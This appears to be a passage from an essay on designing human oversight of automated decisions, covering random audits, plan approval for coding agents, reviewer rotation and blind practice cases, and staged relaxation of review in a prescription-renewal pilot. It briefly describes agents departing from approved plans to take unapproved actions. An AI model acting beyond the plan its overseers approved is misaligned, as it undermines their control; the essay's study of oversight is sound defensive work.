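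The study treats undisclosed income as undetectable, because a job the applicant never mentioned leaves no trace in the file. In the combined approach, reviewers check only the flags in a flagged case, then look at unflagged cases if they have time. Better targeting can therefore draw reviewers' attention away from gaps that no one has identified.

Random sampling is the remedy, and SNAP already uses it. Every month, state officials draw a random sample of households, and auditors recheck the files, interview the recipients and collect new information. Officials know about undisclosed income only because of these audits. Such a sample usually comes too late to protect the people in it, but it shows whether anything else is catching the errors that review misses (the sixth premise) and lets the owners learn about those errors.

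A sample of 300 unflagged cases has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a gap that affects 1 case in 100. For a gap that affects 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the gap, which is why the interviews are worth doing.

### Approving plans, taking turns and practising alone

People can approve an AI agent's plan instead of each command. This also addresses the third premise, because a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and reviewing fewer requests is less tiring. The evidence is only suggestive. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but nobody knows how many of the plans or requested actions were faulty.

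After a developer approves a plan, the agent may still depart from it and take actions the developer never approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The software can prevent departures by stopping the agent when it attempts an action outside the plan, but this causes more interruptions in tasks whose steps are hard to foresee. An agent can also make a mistake while following a sound plan, so destructive steps still need a separate check.

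Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention (the third premise) and giving them work that keeps up their skills (the second). The evidence for both is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is a reason to try shorter shifts, but the experiment did not test rotation. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI, and neither tested whether regular practice would prevent it.

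Reviewers can stay in practice by each deciding one case in 20 without seeing the system's output. Those cases can also serve as the blind second judgments described above and as a measure of competence. This slows the agency somewhat on 5 percent of its work. Where the system is more accurate than its reviewers, a third person should resolve disagreements between them before the decision takes effect. Otherwise, the people in those cases will get worse decisions for the sake of training.

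### Staged release

An organisation can begin by reviewing every case, then relax review for one class of decisions at a time as results come in. Ghanem proposes five criteria for how much autonomy to allow for an action: its consequences, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an adversary might interfere. A benefits agency might soon let software update addresses without review, since claimants can spot and correct a wrong address. It would keep reviewing decisions to stop someone's payments for much longer.

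The Utah pilot moves to its next stage after a set number of patients, 250 in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. It was still in the first stage seven months in, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it.

Suppose physicians check one renewal for each of 250 patients and find no harmful ones. Even if they would have caught every harmful renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. (When no harmful renewals are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.) With 1,000 patients, the limit falls to 0.3 percent. But if physicians catch only 40 percent of harmful renewals, the limit for 250 patients rises to 3 percent. A threshold for moving to the next stage therefore needs to include a measurement of the share of harmful renewals that physicians catch, as well as a number of cases.

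The drugs also differ in risk. If 25 of the 250 patients took blood thinners and the review found no harm among them, the true rate of harm for that class could still be as high as 11 percent. The combined results could justify less review of safer drugs, but they would be weak evidence about blood thinners, for which an unmentioned ulcer matters most. Physicians could keep reviewing blood thinners in advance until that class has enough cases of its own, and phone a random sample of those patients to ask questions the system didn't ask.

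A class of cases with relaxed review should also return to full review if the model is updated or a missed finding leads to harm, and stay there until new results justify relaxing review again. A new version of the model may make different mistakes from the one with the good record, and a single bleed traced to a missed ulcer might reveal a gap that hundreds of clean cases did not.
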